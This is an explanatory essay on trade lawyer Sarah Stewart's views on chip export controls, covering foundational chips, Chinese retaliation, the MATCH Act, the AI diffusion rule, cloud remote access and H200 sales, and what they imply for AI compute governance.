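# What Sarah Stewart's export control positions imply for AI compute governance

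## Who is Sarah Stewart, and what has she said about chip controls?

Sarah V. Stewart is an American trade lawyer and the chief executive of Silverado Policy Accelerator, a non-profit think tank in Washington that works on trade, supply chains and national security. She favours tighter American controls on the technology China uses to make chips. Most of her public work concerns trade and manufacturing, and she treats AI as one of several reasons to care who makes the world's semiconductors. Her positions still matter for compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling, monitoring or allocating access to computing power ("compute"). Training a frontier AI model takes many thousands of specialised processors, and export controls are the US government's main tool for deciding which countries can buy them.

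Stewart began her career as a trade attorney for US manufacturing companies and workers, according to *Sarah Stewart*, a profile from the 21st Century China Center at the University of California San Diego. From 2013 to 2018 she worked at the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the agency that negotiates American trade agreements. She became deputy assistant trade representative for environment and natural resources there, and led the talks on the environment chapter of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement. She later ran Amazon's public policy work on US trade and export controls before joining the think tank Silverado. Its chairman is Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, whose own record on chips partly overlaps with hers.

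### Licences, chips and the machines that make them

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. Most goods leave the United States without one. For items on a control list, the exporter has to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the rules. BIS can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. When newspapers report a ban on selling a chip to China, the rule is usually a licence requirement combined with a policy of refusing applications.

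The requirement can also cover goods made outside the United States, because under the foreign direct product rule Washington claims authority over items produced with American technology. In *The US, China, and Semiconductors*, a podcast episode from the legal publication Lawfare, Patja, Priess and Rasser (2022) discussed the use of this rule to stop companies anywhere in the world from selling certain advanced chips to Chinese buyers without a US licence.

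Export controls on finished AI chips take effect sooner than controls on chipmaking equipment. If BIS refuses a licence for a shipment of Nvidia processors, a Chinese data centre immediately goes without that compute. Blocking a machine that etches or prints circuits has no effect on data centres today, but a Chinese factory will make fewer chips in the years that follow.

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of both advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Gregory Allen, an AI policy analyst, said in an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) that the policy targeted every part of the supply chain, from designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC to the firms that equip the factories. The administration largely did not restrict foundational chips, which are made with older processes, at 28 nanometres or larger,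 and are used in cars, appliances and weapons. Stewart's main argument is about that omission.

### From subsidies to leverage, 2022 to early 2025

Eight months before the October rules, Congress was preparing to spend $52 billion on domestic chip factories under the CHIPS Act. In *How Congress Can Ensure CHIPS Act Funding Advances National Security Interests*, Stewart and Emily Kilcrease, a former trade official who works at the Center for a New American Security, proposed tying the money to a "strategic benefit" test (Kilcrease and Stewart, 2022). The Commerce Department would favour factories that gave the country a capability it had to have at home, or that filled a gap no secure supplier could fill. Applicants would confidentially disclose their operations in adversary countries and any subsidies they received there. Commerce would then judge whether the company was, on balance, building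 up in the United States relative to those countries. A second calculation would limit each grant to what a factory needed to cover the extra cost of building in America, which an industry-backed report had put at about 30 percent.

The two wrote that complete self-sufficiency was "neither a realistic nor a necessary goal", and that chips from allied countries would meet American security needs just as well for a wide range of technologies. They added that geopolitical tension had not yet been a driving factor in the chip shortages of the time.

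A week after the October 2022 controls, Stewart and Alperovitch interviewed Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, on the Silverado Policy Accelerator's podcast. The notes for the episode, *How America Pulled the Plug on China's Chips Sector* (2022), describe the controls as among the most important steps Washington could have taken to deter an invasion of Taiwan. The notes are the think tank's description of its own programme, so they are not evidence of Stewart's view.

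Stewart and four co-authors wrote *Foundational Fabs*, a study of Chinese chip policy that Silverado Policy Accelerator published in October 2023. They found that the United States and its allies had aimed their controls at the leading edge, while Beijing used subsidies and other state support to expand in the foundational segment, which those controls barely touched.

In March 2025, Stewart testified in USTR's investigation of China's chip industry under Section 301, the part of US trade law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. According to USTR's *PRC Semiconductors 301 Investigation Hearing Transcript* (2025), she told the panel that if China dominates foundational chips, it can withhold supply and use that power to push back on American measures that protect advanced technology. When a Defense Department official asked about the military risk, she said that China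 could not yet dominate the advanced end because "we've been preventing it". So she thinks the existing controls work, at least up to a point, though she offered no evidence for that in her answer.

### How cheap chips could weaken controls on AI chips

Stewart (*Dominance by Design*, 2025) gave the full version that June in written testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. She began with China's state support for chip companies. The national chip fund had made over $50 billion in equity investments in its first two phases, with another $47 billion planned for the third, and provincial funds had put in roughly $45 billion. Chip companies also got cheap land and lower taxes. Government bodies owned more than 80 percent of CXMT and more than 90 percent of YMTC, two large memory-chip makers.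 A company with such backing can keep building factories through a slump that would force a private rival to stop. Stewart cited steel and aluminium as precedents, since China now has around half of the world's capacity in these industries.

Stewart cited industry projections that China would have 30 percent of global chipmaking capacity by the end of 2025, against 9 percent for the Americas, and would install three times as much new capacity between 2024 and 2027 as any other country. Industry data showed the supply of 22 and 28 nanometre chips exceeding demand by 230 percent in 2027. That figure covers only one size class, and she conceded that broader figures on overcapacity are hard to obtain. She also expected China's share of all chipmaking capacity to reach only 32 percent by 2027, which is large but not yet comparable to its position in steel.

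Surplus capacity pushes down prices, though Stewart's evidence for this is uneven. The most striking example is silicon carbide, a material for power electronics in electric vehicles and other equipment. One industry representative said Chinese suppliers were offering wafers for as little as $500, when the American firm Wolfspeed had charged $1,500 two years earlier. Wolfspeed's market share fell from 53 percent in 2022 to 34 percent in 2024. Silverado's own research found Chinese chip designers charging 20 to more than 30 percent less than competitors for some products. Her broadest evidence was a BIS survey of older-generation chips, which found that Chinese factories were cheaper for 72 percent of the products where companies could compare prices. The median gap was 10 percent, which is enough to win orders but far smaller than the fall in silicon carbide prices.

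At the March hearing, Richard Clemmer, the chairman of the American silicon carbide company Pallidus, said that the company had abandoned a $650 million expansion after prices fell by 60 percent in a few months. Clemmer was asking for tariffs, so he had good reason to stress the damage. Still, his account fits the sequence Stewart fears, in which prices fall, American factories don't get built, and buyers come to depend on the remaining supplier.

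The size of that dependence varies with what one counts. In 2024 the United States imported $2.1 billion of chips directly from China, which was only 5 percent of its chip imports by value but 34 percent by number. The total was more than 15 billion pieces, of which 1.6 billion were integrated circuits and the rest included simple parts such as diodes and transistors. Other Chinese-made chips arrive inside finished goods, and half of the companies in the BIS survey could not say whether their products contained any. Even cheap chips can be important, because nearly every device with an advanced chip also needs foundational ones, and a missing part worth a few cents can delay production of a car or a missile.

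Stewart concluded from this that by ceding the foundational market, the United States "loses leverage" to take measures such as export controls on advanced chips, because China could retaliate by restricting the supply of ordinary ones. She also wrote that whoever can get the best AI chips will probably shape the "geopolitical trajectory" of the age. Her concern is national power. She linked controls on advanced chips to China's military modernisation, and did not discuss what a dangerous AI model might do or how anyone should oversee its training. For compute governance, a fairly direct inference from her reasoning is that a government can keep up its controls on AI chips only as long as it can bear the retaliation.

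### The test case of critical minerals

Stewart's best evidence that Beijing would retaliate in this way is that it has already done so with minerals. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chipmaking. In a March 2025 assessment that Stewart quoted, US intelligence agencies described the ban as a response to American controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Washington restricted the means of producing compute and Beijing cut off a cheap input, which is very nearly the mechanism she describes.

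China's later restrictions on refined rare earths and rare-earth magnets also fit the pattern. *Export Control Loopholes*, the Foundation for American Innovation's testimony to a congressional subcommittee, cites them as proof that Beijing will use its hold on low-margin, widely used goods as leverage. The witness warned that control over a large share of older chips could bring an advanced economy to a halt, but left it to legislators to decide whether the United States should act to prevent that.

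But Stewart's case for leverage also requires that retaliation win concessions, and Washington made none after the December 2024 ban. It kept its controls and issued more the following month. The autumn of 2025 supports her better. Beijing announced much wider rare-earth controls that October. In the truce that followed, it suspended them for a year, and the United States suspended a new BIS rule that had extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Even then, the U.S. concession concerned corporate ownership and left the limits on AI chips unchanged.

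Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the United States has "escalation dominance" in a trade war with China, meaning it can come out ahead in each further round of retaliation. If McGuire is right, the United States should plan for the threat Stewart describes, but it needn't hold back on controls because of it.

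Chips also differ from minerals in ways that both weaken and strengthen China's leverage. Stewart says that China has cornered the refining of many critical minerals, whereas about two-thirds of chipmaking capacity lies elsewhere. But manufacturers cannot switch chips quickly, because a replacement has to be tested in the product that will use it. The closest thing to a direct test of China's leverage came in October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in China, carmakers ran short of parts, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order. Nexperia makes many of those chips in Europe and sends them to China for packaging, so Beijing's leverage came from packaging rather than from the surplus of Chinese factories that Stewart concentrates on. Still, the episode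 shows that a government can back down over parts that cost almost nothing.

### Build, Protect, Promote

Stewart gave the commission a three-part plan under this name and insisted that the parts would work better together. The "Build" part aims to make American chip factories cheaper. Construction costs in the United States are 37 to 50 percent higher than in major chip-producing countries, so she asked Congress to extend the tax credit for chip factories by at least ten years and expand it to cover materials such as silicon carbide.

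"Promote" means creating demand for American chips. It includes Know Your Chip, the proposal that readers interested in AI are most likely to misread, because Stewart shortens it to KYC. That abbreviation usually stands for "know your customer", which in AI policy refers to checks by cloud providers on the people who rent their computing power. Stewart's proposal would instead require importers to find out where the chips inside their goods were designed and made, much as American seafood importers already have to trace their catch. The requirement would be introduced in stages, starting with riskier products. The authorities would learn how many Chinese chips enter the country inside cars and medical devices, but not who is training an AI model.

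The tracing would also make a tariff discount workable. In Stewart's example, an imported article worth $100 contains $10 of American chips. Customs subtracts four times the chips' value, or $40, from the article's taxable value, so a 10 percent tariff falls from $10 to $6.

"Protect" covers the defensive measures. Stewart wanted Congress to revive a lapsed safeguard against surges of Chinese imports. She also wanted the administration to put tariffs on the chips inside finished products, because a tariff on loose chips alone would catch so little. She suggested considering these tariffs for any country whose supply China could disrupt, not only China, because buyers would otherwise move their orders to other Asian producers. The 2022 essay treated allied supply as usually as good as domestic supply, but by 2025 Stewart was treating some friendly countries as vulnerable to Chinese disruption.

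Under the same heading, she also calls for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, agreed with the Netherlands and Japan if possible and imposed through the foreign direct product rule if not. She has since told NBC News that such "backstopping tools" should be a last resort, "but they need to exist" (reproduced in Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Silverado In-the-News*).

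## Why would controls on chipmaking equipment limit China's AI compute?

Stewart's most direct comment on this dates from April 2026, when members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. She told NBC News that letting China "scale technology just behind the cutting edge" does "as much of a disservice" as giving it the most advanced manufacturing technology (full article reposted by the blogger intuitivefred888, 2026, in *Bill to ban sale of key AI chipmaking equipment to China*). Her quoted words concern manufacturing technology in general. The link to AI comes from the reporter's paraphrase of her view, in which China, without stronger controls, could use older machines to make a larger number of weaker chips and end up with the same overall computing power.

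### Many slow chips against a few fast ones

The compute that goes into training a model is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that peak achieved × time

Training compute is the product of the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that peak achieved, and the training time, so more of one can make up for less of another. For example, an American company might train a model for 100 days on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 5 × 10^15 operations a second, and achieve 40 percent of that peak. A Chinese company with chips one fifth as fast could match that compute in the same time by using five times as many, if it also achieved 40 percent of their peak.

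| | 10,000 fast chips | 50,000 slow chips, on paper | 50,000 slow chips, lower share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip (operations a second) | 5 × 10^15 | 1 × 10^15 | 1 × 10^15 |
| Share of peak achieved | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Total operations in 100 days | 1.7 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 |

The speeds in the example are close to those of real chips. Huawei rates its Ascend 950 at about 10^15 operations a second in the 8-bit arithmetic common in AI work. Nvidia rates its Blackwell chips at roughly 4.5 to 5 times that, and has since moved on to a faster generation.

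The last column accounts for the efficiency that large clusters lose. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so using five times as many adds network traffic and hardware that can fail. Chips also spend time waiting for data from memory. Blackwell chips read about 8 terabytes a second, and Huawei has announced between 1.6 and 4 for the two versions of the Ascend 950. The drop from 40 to 30 percent is an illustration rather than a measurement. To make up for that drop, the Chinese company would need about 67,000 chips instead of 50,000, or another month of training.

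Huawei has already built a system this way. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the older Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72 Blackwell chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's machine had about 1.7 times the peak computing power of Nvidia's and used 3.9 times the electricity, or about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. That is expensive but not prohibitive for a country that can build power plants quickly. So the paraphrased argument is right in principle, but the harder constraint for China is making enough chips.

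### From machines to chips

A factory's output of AI chips depends on how many silicon wafers it processes, how many chips fit on each wafer and what share of those chips work (the yield). In February 2025, the Financial Times reported a yield of close to 40 percent for Huawei's latest AI chips. At that rate, a factory would have to start about 167,000 chips to get the 67,000 in the example, compared with 83,000 at a yield of 80 percent. Better yield can therefore double a country's supply of compute without new factories.

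Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns by shining light onto a coated wafer, affect both the number of wafers a factory can make and its yield. EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print very fine features in one exposure. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, use 193-nanometre light focused through a film of water. To make an advanced chip with one of these, a factory splits a fine pattern across several exposures and etches the wafer in between. Each extra exposure takes machine time, and a slight misalignment can ruin the chip. A Chinese factory without EUV therefore needs more DUV capacity for each advanced wafer, which makes each additional machine more valuable to it.

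Chinese companies have bought hundreds of DUV machines from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography. NBC reported that manufacturers such as SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, can use these machines to produce hundreds of thousands of AI chips, "if not millions". It didn't say over what period or how fast the chips would be. If they ran at a fifth of Blackwell's speed, a million of them would have the same nominal computing power as 200,000 Blackwell chips.

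Taken literally, Stewart's "as much of a disservice" is still too strong. EUV machines would let Chinese factories make faster chips and waste fewer of them, so selling EUV machines would add more compute than selling the same number of DUV machines. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called the EUV ban the "single most important export control" related to AI. But Washington and its allies already withhold EUV machines, and the open policy question is about the older DUV machines.

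Equipment controls would also limit China's supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in stacks beside the processor. The United States restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024, and CXMT, the Chinese company most likely to supply it domestically, would need foreign tools to make it in quantity.

China still relies heavily on foreign suppliers of chipmaking equipment. According to Silverado Policy Accelerator, China's imports of this equipment grew from $10.7 billion in 2016 to $49.2 billion in 2024, more than twice those of Taiwan, the next largest importer, and reached about $51.1 billion in 2025. These totals cover equipment for every kind of chip, including the foundational ones that Stewart worries about most, so they can't be converted into an amount of AI compute.

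The main suppliers of chipmaking equipment are based in a small group of friendly countries. In her 2025 testimony, Stewart cited industry figures that gave American companies 47 percent of equipment revenue in 2022, Japanese companies 26 percent and European companies 18 percent. She added that the American share may be overstated because it counts companies by their headquarters. US factories produced only about $13.8 billion of equipment that year, compared with world sales of $108 billion. The US government therefore needs authority over goods made abroad even to control equipment from some American companies.

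### The MATCH Act

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, in the House on 2 April 2026. Existing rules bar EUV machines from all of China but restrict much other equipment only when it goes to particular companies or factories. Senator Pete Ricketts, who leads the Senate version, said that Beijing easily gets around such restrictions with front companies. Under a countrywide ban, exporters and officials would not have to work out who the real buyer is.

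As introduced, the bill would ban exports of DUV immersion machines to all of China, along with the tools that etch the patterns they print. It would place broader limits on five Chinese companies, including Huawei, CXMT, the memory maker YMTC and the contract manufacturer Hua Hong. It would also bar foreign companies from servicing restricted machines in China, as American companies already are. Officials would have 60 days after passage to identify further chokepoints. The allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the US imposed its own on their companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

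Lawmakers have since weakened some of these controls. Tom's Hardware reported that they dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etch tools, which carve deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. The change to servicing probably affects compute more. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that ASML and others would now need American permission to service restricted tools, whereas the earlier text would have banned servicing them. The effect would then depend on how often BIS grants permission.

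The bill has come further than most export control legislation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Lawmakers later moved to attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill, together with two bills on finished AI chips. In November a spy scandal around Nvidia's chief executive added momentum to all three bills, and House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of growing consensus on limiting chip exports, according to Reuters's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the measures. Faisal describes his approval as the last that negotiators needed. As of 4 December 2026, the MATCH Act was on course to become law as part of the defence bill, which Congress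 had not yet passed.

### Allies first, then pressure

Stewart would seek agreement with the Netherlands and Japan before falling back on the foreign direct product rule. In her 2025 testimony, she suggests offering them incentives such as lower tariffs on some of the goods they sell to America.

The rule can reach ASML because its machines contain American technology, such as light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego. The MATCH Act would apply the rule to equipment made in allied countries, according to the Office of Rep. Goodlander's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. A Dutch company that shipped a covered machine without a US licence would then be breaking American law, even if the Dutch government had allowed the shipment.

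The act resembles Stewart's sequence, with two differences. Its reported terms rely on diplomacy and a deadline, and don't include her tariff incentive. It would also direct the Commerce Department to use its powers once the deadline passed, whereas her testimony leaves the administration free to consider the foreign direct product rule. A fixed date makes the threat more believable but leaves less room for a partial deal with the Netherlands or Japan.

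Stewart also has a commercial reason for wanting allies to participate. She wrote that restricting only American equipment for foundational chips "cedes" the market to Japanese and Dutch competitors. Something similar has already happened under the existing rules. NBC reported that the main American equipment makers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, have lost market share to companies in allied countries, some of which still sell to Chinese factories on American blacklists. In that situation, American companies lose sales and the control does little to slow China down.

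### Equipment for foundational chips is a different target

In 2025, Stewart recommended new controls on chipmaking equipment, "especially for foundational chipmaking", and on the parts that keep it running. Her main purpose was to slow the growth of China's capacity in ordinary chips, because of the leverage that capacity gives Beijing. The MATCH Act has a different main purpose, though readers who come to Stewart from AI policy could easily treat her recommendations as an early version of it.

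She also suggested two laws. One would let the Commerce Department temporarily block exports of equipment that China was importing to dominate a supply chain, even if the technology is already widely available. The other would require equipment makers that take federal money or tax credits to put American and allied customers ahead of Chinese ones. The second could affect AI compute when machines are scarce, since Chinese factories would wait longer for them, but Stewart did not present it that way.

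A control on machines that can make only older chips would do little to limit training compute directly. Those chips go into products such as cars and washing machines, and even large numbers of them would not make a useful AI cluster. An immersion DUV machine, however, can make 28-nanometre chips with single exposures or far more advanced chips with repeated exposures. Blocking these machines therefore limits AI compute and also slows the expansion in foundational (older) chips that Stewart wants to contain.

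The overlap also makes enforcement harder, because a buyer can truthfully say that a machine is going to a factory for older chips and later move it or change what the factory makes. This risk is a good argument for a countrywide rule on immersion machines, but a weaker one for controlling all foundational equipment, which would cost allied companies far more in sales for each unit of compute denied. Anyone who wants equipment controls for AI governance could therefore support the DUV ban and reject the wider proposal.

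### Machines already in China

A sales ban would take effect after China had acquired much of the equipment it needs. In the last quarter of 2025, China was still ASML's largest market, with 36 percent of net system sales. The MATCH Act would not remove the machines China already has, and the 150-day period would give Chinese buyers time to stock up unless governments delayed shipments.

In 2025, Stewart accepted that China had "arguably" already imported significant quantities of chipmaking equipment, but pointed out that the machines need frequent servicing, which controls on parts and technology would restrict. Michelle Nie, an AI policy expert at the Center for a New American Security, told NBC that servicing is "a major way China gets around" the controls. Experts also told NBC that some Chinese factories have upgraded DUV machines to approach the performance of EUV. In the arithmetic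 above, poor servicing reduces the number of wafers processed when machines break down, and lowers the yield when they are badly adjusted.

This is why the softened servicing clause could decide how much the act achieves. If BIS refuses most servicing requests, Chinese output of advanced chips should fall gradually as parts wear out, though local technicians and stockpiled spares would delay the effect. If BIS routinely approves them, China can maintain its existing machines, and the act limits only how many it adds. That limit would still matter if China needs several times as many chips to match each new American cluster.

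### Allied resistance and lost sales

The Dutch government told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales in China was unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" before a technology summit on 2 December, and that the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, voiced serious concerns. Its publisher, People's Daily Online, is a Chinese state outlet with a strong incentive to publicise a quarrel between allies, but the position it reports matches what the Dutch told Politico.

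The dispute is partly about who decides. Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing in November that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. A Dutch government could hold that view and still agree to restrict some DUV sales, the outcome Stewart says she prefers. Forcing the issue is risky for compute governance because Washington would be pressuring the government it relies on for its most valuable control, the ban on selling EUV machines to China. ASML is the only maker of those machines, and the ban has depended on Dutch licensing since 2019.

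The MATCH Act could also hurt ASML financially, since the company expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China. Pascoe (2026), in *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*, reports that the bank also expects earnings per share to fall by roughly 12 percent. In the bank's worst case, ASML would lose up to half of its revenue from servicing immersion machines. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML could survive a loss on that scale, particularly while demand for AI chips keeps orders from other countries high. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has also warned that the act would speed up Chinese rivals' progress, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*.

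Stewart's tariff incentive looks more useful than its brief mention in her testimony suggests, because the Dutch economy would bear much of the cost of a policy designed in Washington, and lower US tariffs would offset some of it. But the tariff relief would go to Dutch exporters in general, while the losses would fall on ASML and its suppliers, so the Dutch government would still have to satisfy a powerful company.

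### Retaliation

When lawmakers moved to put the three bills into the defence package in July, Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Jeff Koch, a semiconductor manufacturing analyst at SemiAnalysis, told NBC that prohibiting all DUV exports would be "a pretty serious escalation" and that he would expect China to react. China had already responded with restrictions on minerals in December 2024.

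Stewart has called for both controls on chipmaking equipment and measures to rebuild the US supply of foundational chips, without saying which should come first. By her own reasoning, the United States is exposed to retaliation until it has rebuilt that supply, and new factories take years. The MATCH Act's controls on allied companies could begin about five months after it becomes law. Waiting for the factories would let China import perhaps another $50 billion of equipment each year, some of it for AI chips, but acting now would mean facing Beijing's response before the factories exist.

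## What does her reasoning imply for the diffusion rule and rented cloud compute?

Equipment controls work slowly, and a Chinese AI company does not have to wait for Chinese factories. It can buy American-designed chips when Washington licenses the sale, or rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. Stewart does not appear to have commented publicly on the diffusion rule, sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China or remote access, so her positions on them are inferred here from her statements on equipment and allies.

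Dmitri Alperovitch, Silverado's chairman, has spoken directly about finished chips. In a December 2025 interview he called the decision to allow H200 sales "a disaster". In April 2026 he told a House committee that Washington must "hold the line on export controls and close the loopholes", according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). He compared supplying China with cutting-edge AI chips to "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race". These are his own positions, and Stewart has not said whether she shares them.

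### How the diffusion rule worked

The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. Exporters already needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to China and several dozen other countries. The rule extended that requirement to the whole world, with exceptions that depended on which of three tiers a country was in. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, there were 19 low-risk destinations, 25 embargoed ones and a middle tier of all other countries.

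Buyers in the top tier, which included Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, faced few limits. Buyers in China and the rest of the bottom tier could expect to be refused. The White House capped each middle-tier country at about 50,000 advanced chips, but a government could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

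A company could get far more by proving its data centres were secure. An approved middle-tier company could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 chips over two years. Approved companies from the top tier could build in middle-tier countries if they kept at least 75 percent of their AI compute in the top tier and put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States.

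The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it again. The controls applied to unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, somewhat less than the 1.7 × 10^26 in the earlier example of 10,000 fast chips running for 100 days. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, nobody could export such weights to the bottom tier. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the top tier could store them, and only in data centres that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt.

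### The dispute over caps

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the diffusion rule as an attempt at compromise. The US government wanted other countries to build their AI industries on American technology, but also wanted the most capable systems to stay under the physical control of the United States and its closest allies.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which supported the rule, argued in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* that controlling compute is the most promising way to steer where AI power goes, because compute is a bottleneck for every major AI company in every country. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also backed the rule in a comment that April but asked for changes. It wanted fewer chips to be exempt from review, because smugglers could split large purchases into small ones. It also wanted more chips for middle-tier countries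 that secured their data centres and signed agreements with Washington.

Nvidia attacked the rule the day it was released. Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, wrote that officials had drafted it in secret and that it would damage American competitiveness without making the country safer. Nvidia and Anthropic both had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that want them.

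A less self-interested objection was that the rule capped chip exports to most of the world, even to NATO members such as Poland and Portugal. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), predicted that governments in this middle tier would slowly drift away from American control as they assembled enough technology of their own to gain some independence. It also described an odd incentive in the rule's controls on model weights. A developer who trained an advanced model on American chips could escape those controls by publishing the weights, and China could then download them too.

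In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. The rule formally remained in place until 19 November 2026, when BIS rescinded most of it, including the export classification for model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips survives.

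### Renting a chip is not exporting it

American export law regulates the movement of things. Shipping a server from Taiwan to Malaysia is a "reexport" if the server falls under US jurisdiction, and handing it to a different company inside Malaysia is an "in-country transfer". BIS can require a licence for either. But when a Malaysian data centre rents time on that server to engineers in Shanghai, the server stays where it is. BIS had long held that selling computing capacity over the internet is a service and not, by itself, an export. Separate restrictions on support for weapons programmes and military intelligence could still apply.

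The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips. In 2025, Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, including some foreign use of chips that never leave the United States. The House has passed the bill, but it had not become law when the administration issued its own rule on the subject in November 2026.

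Any control on renting depends on know-your-customer checks, because only the cloud provider can find out who is behind an account. The provider would have to trace the customer's ownership through any parent companies. Commerce proposed a similar rule in January 2024 that would also have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers' largest training runs, but the Biden administration left office without finishing it. Identity checks also can't establish what the chips are used for, since a properly identified company can use the same chips to recommend videos or to train a frontier model.

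### The H200 decision

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the approach to export policy "haphazard and transactional" in *Warner's Statement on Trump's Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025).

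The licensing terms followed in January, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse such exports with a case-by-case review. It limits total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to 50 percent of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. Exporters must show that the sales won't delay American orders, and a third-party laboratory in the United States must test each shipment. The Chinese recipient must also run know-your-customer checks to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

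The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) calculated that these terms would let China acquire almost 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, more than twice what Chinese factories were expected to make that year. It judged the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. For example, the remote access condition relies on a company in China to police its own customers, and American officials have few ways to check whether it does.

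An H200 is rated at about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, twice the rating of Huawei's Ascend 950, so 900,000 H200s would equal about 1.8 million Ascends. If Stewart's concern is China's total computing power, sales on that scale would cancel out much of what equipment controls achieve for several years. Her reasoning leads most directly to Alperovitch's conclusion on this point.

The ceiling has so far mattered less than how many chips China buys. A senior Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). When a senator pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that April about top-quality chips going to China, he answered, "They have not bought any as of today" (Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’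 despite Chinese demand*).

### Chinese companies abroad: the rules of May and November 2026

Selling the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, requires a licence, because the requirement depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed this in guidance on 31 May 2026. The requirement dates from November 2023, but the diffusion rule had moved part of it to another section of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, exporters had some reason to wonder whether the requirement still applied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig interprets the guidance to mean that it had applied throughout.

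That still left data centres that Chinese companies use but do not own. The government acted on these during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that sells Chinese customers computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would be illegal under much older rules. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that Commerce had been late to restrict chip exports to the company, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Commerce and the Justice Department replied that an investigation had been under way since 2024.

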